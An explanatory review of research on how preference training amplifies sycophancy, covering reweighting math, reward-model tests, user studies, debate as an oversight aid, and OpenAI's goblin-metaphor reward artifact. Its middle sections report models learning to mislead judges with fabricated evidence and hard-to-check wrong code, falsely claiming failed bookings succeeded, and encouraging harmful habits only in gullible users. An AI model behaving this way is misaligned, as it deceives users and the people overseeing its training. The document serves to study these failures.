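In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the condition that separates these cases. They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and divide the possible answers by whether they agree with it.

Let $q$ be the share of the reference policy's answers that agree. Write $m_a$ for the average over agreeing answers of exp($s$ × reward), the multiplier in the reweighting formula, and $m_c$ for its average over corrections, both weighted by how often the reference policy gives each answer. After tuning, the share that agrees is

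$$q_s=\frac{q\,m_a}{q\,m_a+(1-q)\,m_c}$$

Subtracting the original share gives the change:

$$q_s-q=\frac{q(1-q)\,(m_a-m_c)}{q\,m_a+(1-q)\,m_c}$$

Everything on the right except $m_a-m_c$ is positive, so tuning increases agreement exactly when $m_a$ is larger than $m_c$.

Suppose 20% of the reference policy's answers agree with the user and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. Then $m_a=e^s$ and $m_c=1$. At $s=1$ the share of agreeing answers rises to $0.2e/(0.2e+0.8)$, or about 40%, and at $s=3$ it reaches 83%.

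The factor $q(1-q)$ is small when the reference policy almost never agrees with the false belief. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively safe from this amplification. This holds under weak optimisation, but strong optimisation can make rare answers common. If only 1% of the reference answers in the example above agreed with the false belief, optimisation at $s=3$ would raise that share to 17%.

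At low $s$, exp($s$ × reward) is close to 1 + $s$ × reward, so the direction of the change depends only on which group has the higher average reward. At high $s$, a few answers with very high rewards can dominate the averages. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which this reverses the effect, and the reverse can happen in either direction. In each row of this table, 20% of the reference answers agree:

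| Learned rewards | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing answers get 1, corrections get 0 | 40% | 65% | 83% |
| The same, except that one correction in 100 gets 3 | 36% | 27% | 6% |
| Corrections get 1, agreeing answers get 0, except that one agreeing answer in 100 gets 3 | 10% | 15% | 51% |

In the last row, corrections have a much higher average reward, and a developer who tested the model at $s=1$ would find that tuning had halved sycophancy. But at $s=3$, about half of all answers agree with the user's mistake. So the average reward of each group is not enough to predict the effect of stronger training.

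### From judges' choices to the reward

The rewards in these examples were invented, but in practice they come from judges' comparisons. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can show which group judges prefer. For each such pair, the preference can be measured as the logarithm of the odds that the agreeing answer wins. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average of this measure over all pairs equals how much higher the average reward is for agreeing answers than for corrections, provided that the Bradley–Terry model describes the judges correctly and there is enough data. If the average is positive, weak optimisation will increase sycophancy.

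Answers that agree with the user can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers each beat corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win about 54% of comparisons. Their average log-odds of winning are $0.9\times0.41-0.1\times4.60$, or −0.09, so their average reward is lower than that of the corrections.

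Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why judges might favour agreement. A judge may find an agreeing answer kinder to the user, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the judge may hold the same mistaken belief and think the agreeing answer is right. They conjecture that if the second reason matters much, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from that person, whereas a crowd worker reading someone else's prompt may have no stake in it.

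### Testing the condition on open reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user challenges an answer the model has already given. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored them with three open reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Each reward model gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

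Shapira and colleagues obtained the candidate answers with two system prompts, one telling the model to support the user's view and the other telling it to put accuracy first, so these were not answers the model would normally have given. The instructions can change an answer's tone as well as its content, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the difference in reward may come from a warmer or more confident style. They also did not control for length. Some of the prompts contain no false belief to correct, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The 30–40% figure is therefore a rough estimate of how often these reward models favour agreement with a mistake.

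The best-of-n test used ordinary answers from a different model. Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by whether the reward model had favoured agreement or correction. As the number of draws grew, sycophancy rose on the first set and fell on the second. The reward model's preference on the artificial answers therefore also held for ordinary ones.

The test used the same reward model to split the prompts and select the answers, so it provides little evidence about where that model's preferences came from. It does help explain the mixed results for Claude 2, because a reward model can increase sycophancy on some prompts and reduce it on others. The overall effect depends on which prompts a test contains.

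### A penalty on agreement

If a reward model favours agreement, developers can subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops tuning from increasing sycophancy. The penalty multiplies $m_a$ by $e^{-s\lambda}$ and leaves $m_c$ unchanged. To keep the share of agreeing answers where it was, the two must be equal:

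$$e^{-s\lambda}m_a=m_c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{s}\log\frac{m_a}{m_c}$$

If $m_a$ is already smaller than $m_c$, no penalty is needed. The policy trained with this penalty has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinarily tuned policy among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference policy. In that sense, it keeps as much as possible of what ordinary tuning would have achieved.

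In the first row of the table above, the right penalty is 1 at every strength. In the last row it is zero at $s=1$ and about 0.47 at $s=3$, so a developer who trains harder has to recalculate it. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation in practice. Shapira and colleagues instead propose a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. This controls average sycophancy but may leave sycophancy on individual prompts worse than before.

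The penalty also leaves agreement at the reference policy's level, so if the reference policy agreed with 40% of false beliefs, the corrected model would too.

A greater difficulty is determining during training whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer agrees with it. A language model or a smaller classifier trained for the purpose could do this. But users often imply their views without stating them, and an answer can support a false belief through the selection of facts it includes. Shapira and colleagues warn that any such detector will make errors and that the model may learn to exploit them during training.

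To see how, return to the example in which 20% of reference answers agree and get a reward of 1. Suppose the detector catches 95% of agreeing answers and training applies a penalty of 1 to those. The remaining 5% keep their full reward:

| | Reference policy | s = 3 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that agree | 20% | 33% | 68% |
| Answers that the detector reports as agreeing | 19% | 16% | 8% |

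At $s=5$, sycophancy as measured by the detector has more than halved, but actual sycophancy has more than tripled. Training has moved the model towards the kinds of agreement the detector cannot recognise. Developers would need a different test, or human readers, to notice the increase.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling by subtracting a similar penalty. It is still an open question whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of tuning than a cruder one.

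### Sycophancy before preference tuning

The theory describes how tuning changes sycophancy from its starting level, which may already be high. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open model families. They tested whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it sides with the user's stated opinions, and whether its answers protect the user's self-image, which is called social sycophancy. Higher scores mean more sycophancy, and 50% on the opinion test would be neutral.

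| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
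| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference tuning raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference tuning began. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came during a later stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

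Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data by measuring how strongly each example activated an internal pattern that the models use when they agree with a user. On average, supervised fine-tuning examples activated it about as strongly as preference data, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them. This doesn't settle which stage matters more, because preference tuning learns from the difference between two answers, and its influence can't be judged well from the number of examples. In all three families, the preferred answers activated the pattern more than the rejected ones did, consistent with what Sharma and colleagues found in human choices.

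Preference-tuned commercial models wrote some of the fine-tuning examples, so the open models may have inherited sycophancy from them. Yang and colleagues could not trace this. Their models were also small, and their preference stages used DPO or a related method. The results are good evidence that preference tuning doesn't cause all sycophancy, but the study didn't test what happens when a company adds a reward based on its own users' ratings.

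*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the disagreement between earlier studies by separating two behaviours. The researchers tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Base models already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further if the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their answer when a user simply objected to it. Every version with further training gave way to these objections more often than its base model.

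They also show why counting how often a model changes its answer can mislead. Suppose a model's correct answer leads a wrong one by 1 in log-odds, and a user's suggestion shifts the log-odds by 1.5 toward the wrong one, so the model changes its answer. If later training increases the lead to 3, the same 1.5 shift no longer changes the answer. Tuned models tend to have larger leads, so they can look more resistant to a suggestion than they are.

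Training for a friendly personality can also increase sycophancy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compares original models with versions trained to be warmer, asking each the same questions with and without a wrong belief from the user. The difference between the two error rates measures the effect of the user's belief. OpenAI had also been adjusting GPT-4o's personality, and this comparison is closer to a controlled test of that factor than anything OpenAI published. It does not show that warmth caused GPT-4o's sycophancy.

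### Deployed assistants and their users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 assistants from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They counted how often each one endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, leaving out answers that took no clear position. On 3,027 requests for advice, the assistants endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people did. People endorsed it 39% of the time, and the 48% appears to mean percentage points. On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the assistants endorsed the action 47% of the time.

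Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The assistants took the user's side in 51% of cases. The human rate is 0% only because of this selection, and individual readers would sometimes have disagreed with the community's verdict.

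*When the market asks no price* cites another result from ELEPHANT, the test of social sycophancy that Yang and colleagues used. When researchers presented a moral conflict from each side in turn, models told both parties they were right in 48% of cases. This is stronger evidence of sycophancy than a high rate of agreement, because a model that was lenient but consistent about right and wrong would not side with both parties.

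Cheng and colleagues tested assistants from GPT-4o's generation, so newer ones may behave differently. But the more recent open models that Yang and colleagues tested still sided with users' opinions more than 90% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on users in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most people would consider them at fault, then read either a sycophantic answer or one that agreed with the majority. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model.

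| | First imagined-conflict study | Second imagined-conflict study | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Increase in feeling "in the right" | 62% | 43% | 25% |
| Decrease in willingness to repair the relationship | 28% | 21% | 10% |

Making the tone warmer or more neutral did not significantly change these effects, nor did telling participants that the answer came from a person. In an exploratory analysis, the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view, which may be one reason participants were reluctant to make amends.

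The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three. All the experiments measured what people said they would do after a single interaction, not whether they later apologised. They also compared sycophantic answers with critical ones, so part of the difference may come from the critical answers making people less sure of themselves.

Evidence about more serious harm is weaker. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI use, cites a study by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to continue longer when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. This correlation may arise because people with stronger delusions both talk longer and draw more endorsement from the model.

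Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This was also true of the participants who had discussed their own conflicts, who were in much the same position as a ChatGPT user deciding whether to press thumbs-up. A company that trained on their ratings would have rewarded the model that left them less willing to apologise.

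## When training teaches a model to convince its judges

The gold-model experiments left out the mistakes people make when judging answers. To study those mistakes, researchers need tasks where they know the right answer but the judges don't. They can then check whether training on human approval makes a model's answers correct more often or only more convincing.

Let $c$ be the share of a model's answers that are correct, $a_r$ the share of right answers that judges accept, and $a_w$ the share of wrong answers that they accept. The approval rate is

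$$A=c\,a_r+(1-c)\,a_w$$

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and judges accept 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Approval is then 55%. To reach 65% through accuracy alone, the model would have to get 83% of its answers right. It could reach the same approval with no gain in accuracy if judges accepted 60% of its wrong answers instead of 40%. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises expected approval by $a_r-a_w$, the difference between the two acceptance rates, so approval rewards accuracy less when judges are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

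### Higher approval without higher accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish three rewards: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time accepts it, and the automatic score that training raises. The automatic score imitates the person's judgment, which is itself a stand-in for correctness.

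In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about passages from the QuALITY data set, which averaged 5,000 tokens. It had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. In the other task, a DeepSeek-Coder model of the same size wrote programs for problems from APPS, a programming benchmark averaging 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

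For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on people's verdicts on similar arguments (the task-specific reward) and another on votes from LMArena (the general reward). They didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Instead, they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests for its problem, because judges in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

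They then hired 35 people to judge the answers to questions, giving them three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, giving them ten minutes for each. The students could run the programs on their own tests. Each task had 250 questions. Judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after PPO.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
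|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | No clear gain | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Judges' error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Judges' error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

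The last two rows cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each column. With the task-specific reward, judges made more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random.

Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the column, so a few gullible judges can't account for the increase. Carelessness is also unlikely, because the students spent slightly longer on the later programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. The programming result is the least certain of the three, since it depends on only ten people and barely reaches statistical significance.

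Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based directly on correctness and had judges evaluate answers to 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, and judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that flaws in the rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong answers more convincing.

### How the wrong answers changed

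Before PPO, the question-answering model already invented evidence, but the evidence was often irrelevant, or the argument began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After PPO, the model invented more plausible evidence and chose quotations from the passage that better supported the wrong answer. Its arguments were also more consistent, and their reasoning errors were harder to notice.

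Incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated control flow. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that judges look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Judges therefore had to rely more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, a program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The model's earlier program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test the judge tried.

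This could happen without the model having learned anything about its judges. Suppose an incorrect program has a 40% chance of passing each simple test, independently of the others, so it passes three such tests about 6% of the time. If training on simple tests raises the chance to 80%, such a program will pass all three about 51% of the time. The reward and the judges relied on the same kind of check, so we would expect improvement on one to carry over to the other.

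The errors were also hard to detect from inside the model. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In earlier research, a probe had almost perfect accuracy at identifying bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on programs from ordinary RLHF, the probe did little better than chance.

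### Flaws in the training set-up

Most people would need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, but the judges had three. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the judges' skill, so the experiment can't show how much either contributed. Their models were also small, and a reward based on two simple tests is easier to exploit than one that checks a program thoroughly.

The training itself had a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the published code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the question-answering model. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it rated about 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to determine the right answer. The reward models received only the question, the two possible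 answers and the model's argument, so they could not check the argument against the passage.

In the approval formula, $a_r$ and $a_w$ were probably almost equal for these reward models. Training could therefore make arguments more plausible but could do little to make answers more accurate. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, the model learned to favor one option, either A or B, choosing it about 98% of the time. The supervised model that training started from already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

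They then gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy now rose along with the reward during training, reaching about 70%, whereas the accuracy of Wen and colleagues' model had stayed near 50%.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their results don't fully support this. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The new model or the new prompts must therefore have made some difference too. Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the human evaluation. A model whose accuracy stays at chance could still become more convincing, which is the effect Wen and colleagues measured with people.

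According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws were intentional, because real judges also work with limited information. Wen added that judges in earlier work on the same data set did not have the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help, and that the original paper described its training as standard practice without mentioning the missing text.

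The criticism is convincing for the question-answering results. Those results show what can happen when neither the model nor the reward model can check the answer, so they are poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, where both normally receive the whole prompt. They are still relevant because people use assistants for work they can't check, but the effect size in the table is not a reliable estimate for current assistants.

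The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. Its code shortened about a third of the task descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable ones. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, so it isn't known how much of the increase in accepted errors would remain without those limits.

### Misleading only the users who reward it

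Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers. Carroll had earlier helped lead a study of a harder case, in which the user also gives the feedback. In that study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of training, the researchers collected ratings of the updated model's answers and trained it again.

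In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. Admitting the error tended to earn bad ratings, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked to the assistant as they would to a therapist about a harmful habit, such as drug use, and approved of answers that encouraged it. The model had already been trained to be safe and behaved well at first, but it began encouraging the habit within a few rounds of training.

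Real users would not all reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. The first group, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, rewarded validation. The second group, whose descriptions implied that they were independent, rewarded sound advice. Even when the first group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions did not tell the model that the first group was gullible but differed consistently in other ways.

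The reweighting formula helps explain why such a small group can matter. It applies to each prompt separately, so the multiplier for a harmful answer to a gullible user doesn't depend on how many independent users there are. A real model uses the same parameters for all its prompts, so training on the majority might have overwhelmed the effect, but it did not in this experiment.

Average metrics can easily miss behaviour like this. If the assistant gives harmful answers to only 2% of users, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of containing no harmful answers. Standard benchmarks are even less likely to find the behaviour, because their prompts don't include the personal details that trigger it. When Williams and colleagues ran existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gullible users scored the same as the original.

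They also tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety data into each round of training. This improved the benchmark scores but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. The second was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the assistant went from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded to talking users out of making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

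The experiments used simulated users, and the researchers chose which of them would reward harmful answers. In practice, the people most easily influenced may be harder to identify from what they write. Williams and colleagues argue that targeting is less likely with paid judges, since the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer and can learn only what works on judges in general. A user's own messages reveal much more. ChatGPT's memory provides the information needed for targeting, and its thumbs ratings provide the incentive. Both were involved in the GPT-4o update, although that does not show that the update targeted anyone.

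### Helping judges find the errors

The main reply to these results is that developers don't have to rely on hurried, unaided judges. Anything that widens the gap between $a_r$ and $a_w$ makes approval a better guide to accuracy. Giving judges more time should help with QuALITY, whose answer key comes from groups of three to five people working without a time limit. But this is expensive, and for some tasks judges would need expertise as well as time, so researchers have tried using AI systems to help judges.

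AI help is risky if judges simply accept the AI system's opinion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied people checking factual claims on which an AI assistant had low confidence. When the assistant showed them only the evidence it had found, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims it had judged correctly, with no significant loss on the others. Some other kinds of assistance helped more when the assistant was right but did more harm when it was wrong, so overall accuracy didn't improve. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing an AI model's two best answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

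AI critics, which look for faults in an answer, have a similar weakness. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that critics endorsed 22% to 53% of wrong answers and objected to 1% to 16% of right ones, across five pairs of models on puzzles and programming problems. A judge who relied on these critics would therefore often miss errors.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, so the judge should hear objections to both. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic. About half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Then either two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued, one for each statement, or a single copy argued for one of them.

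| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Individual judges improved by a statistically significant amount, but their accuracy after the debate was only 57.6%, or 53 correct verdicts out of 92, which is too few to rule out chance. The judges who heard debates also started out less accurate than those with a single adviser, so they had more room to improve. Voting produced the best results, though it helps only when most judges are right after the debate. The voting figures come from reanalysing individual judgements. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards gave no further benefit.

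Debate may work better on other topics. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges reached 70.1% accuracy on claims about COVID-19.

Carro and colleagues also found that confident judges were more reliable. Those who reported at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, though they gave only about 28% of the verdicts. A developer could train only on confident verdicts, but a filter that works on ordinary answers could fail once a model has trained on the verdicts that pass it. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiments, judges became more likely to accept wrong answers with complete confidence after the model was trained.

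The debaters in Carro and colleagues' study did not train against their judges either. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested such training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, but with an AI judge instead of people. They trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging whether its answers were correct. Without a critic, the judge approved more and more answers while the share of correct ones eventually fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise answers, and received a higher reward when the judge rejected them.

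With the critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the actual answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference between the flawed judge and a perfect one.

This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the criticism. In earlier runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they can leave a critic too little space to explain a complicated error.

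## A personality reward that spread goblin metaphors

OpenAI named several changes that might have made its GPT-4o update sycophantic, but could not say how much each contributed. A year later, it traced a stranger and less harmful habit to a single reward signal. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its models had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, increasingly with successive releases. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, including "sensible little goblin" and "ovens are filthy little goblins".

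The habit attracted wide attention in late April 2026, when people noticed an odd line in the system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding app. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that the line barred the new GPT-5.5 model from mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, which a Codex employee denied, according to Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins*. OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April.

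### Tracing the habit to a reward

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, so staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

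GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality. One option, "Nerdy", used a system prompt that described a playful mentor who undercuts pretension with humour. It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. To compare the number of mentions per response under Nerdy with the number elsewhere, divide each share of mentions by the matching share of responses:

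$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy. The system prompt could explain part of this, because a model told to be playful will probably use more fanciful metaphors. But mentions had also increased from one release to the next, which made OpenAI suspect the training.

During reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to the same task. OpenAI used Codex to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. Comparing within a task matters because tasks that invite fanciful language may get higher scores for unrelated reasons. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, favouring the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

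The 76.2% figure is unlikely to be due to chance. It requires at least 21 datasets, with creature words scoring higher in 16 of them. If the datasets were independent and each had an even chance of favouring creature words, 16 or more out of 21 would do so about 1% of the time. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were, but a small advantage could have been enough to spread the metaphors. By the reweighting formula, an extra 0.2 points at $s=10$ multiplies the odds of an answer by about seven.

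The comparison does not show that the reward responded to the words themselves, because answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. A direct test would replace the goblin in an answer with an ordinary metaphor and score both versions, but OpenAI reports no such test. Training would make goblins more common in either case, just as it makes answers longer when length is only correlated with quality.

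It's also unclear whether the reward was based on human preferences. Mother Jones attributes the high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI doesn't say who or what supplied the judgements.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. The reweighting formula treats each prompt separately, so it predicts no change in other answers. OpenAI checked this by tracking how often creature words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

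Two rates can grow by the same proportion but by very different absolute amounts. If "goblin" appears in 7.8% of Nerdy answers and 0.1% of the rest, and both rates double, the first rises by 7.8 percentage points and the second by only 0.1. But ChatGPT gives 39 times as many ordinary answers as Nerdy ones, so a third of the answers containing "goblin" would still be ordinary ones.

If the model had learned to use creature words only when asked to be nerdy, their rate without the prompt would have stayed flat. The parallel rise suggests that training changed parameters the model uses in both conditions. Another cause, such as a different reward that slightly favoured the same words, could also have raised both rates, but this is less likely because the audit singled out the Nerdy reward. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without that reward and check whether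 goblins still became more common in ordinary answers, which it doesn't report having done.

Harmful advice did not spread this way in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, where most of the simulated users rewarded sound advice. The goblin habit may have spread because, presumably, nothing in OpenAI's training discouraged an occasional goblin metaphor in an ordinary answer.

A later outside test had more complicated results. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) told a small model to answer ordinary requests in the nerdy style and always include a goblin. They then fine-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to imitate the answers that included one. They varied the system prompt used in this training and counted goblins under the training prompt and under others.

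Training under the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt produced a goblin habit that stayed mostly within that prompt, with the goblin rate on average 62 percentage points lower under other prompts. The habit spread much more after training under "You are a helpful assistant". The 8-billion-parameter model then mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others.

The order of training also mattered. This table gives averages for three system prompts:

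| Goblin training | Rate under the chosen prompt | Rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Only without a system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Only under the chosen prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| First without a system prompt, then under the chosen one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Zhao and colleagues propose that models have a default persona that influences their behaviour under every prompt. If the training prompt evokes something close to that persona, training changes the persona and the new behaviour appears everywhere. Across four behaviours and 15 training prompts, the trained behaviour spread less to other prompts when the training prompt's internal representation was further from the default, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two models.

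In the second row of the table, the rate under the chosen prompt is about 160 times the rate elsewhere. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, because the habit was also concentrated in ChatGPT, where a response was 78 times as likely to show it with the rewarded personality as without it. Ordinary answers still mattered because there were so many of them.

These models learned by imitating examples that all contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's learned from a reward that favoured some answers over others. The results therefore can't show how far reinforcement learning alone would spread the habit under the Nerdy prompt. They are more relevant to what happens once goblin-filled answers become examples for ordinary fine-tuning.

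### Reused answers

OpenAI describes such a feedback loop. The reward favoured a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contained creature words. The model then used those words more often, and some of its answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the words more common still. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as part of the same pattern, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

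Reuse can turn a constant pressure into a growing one. Suppose a creature word appears in 0.1% of fresh fine-tuning answers, each model starts at the average rate in its fine-tuning data, and the reward then triples that rate. The fourth model trains without the reward:

| Share of data reused from the previous model | First model | Second | Third | Fourth, no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
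| Half | 0.30% | 0.60% | 1.05% | 0.58% |
| All | 0.30% | 0.90% | 2.70% | 2.70% |

In this example, the rate levels off if developers reuse less than a third of the data. Otherwise, it keeps growing for as long as they apply the reward. After they remove the reward, reused answers still pass the habit on to the next model.

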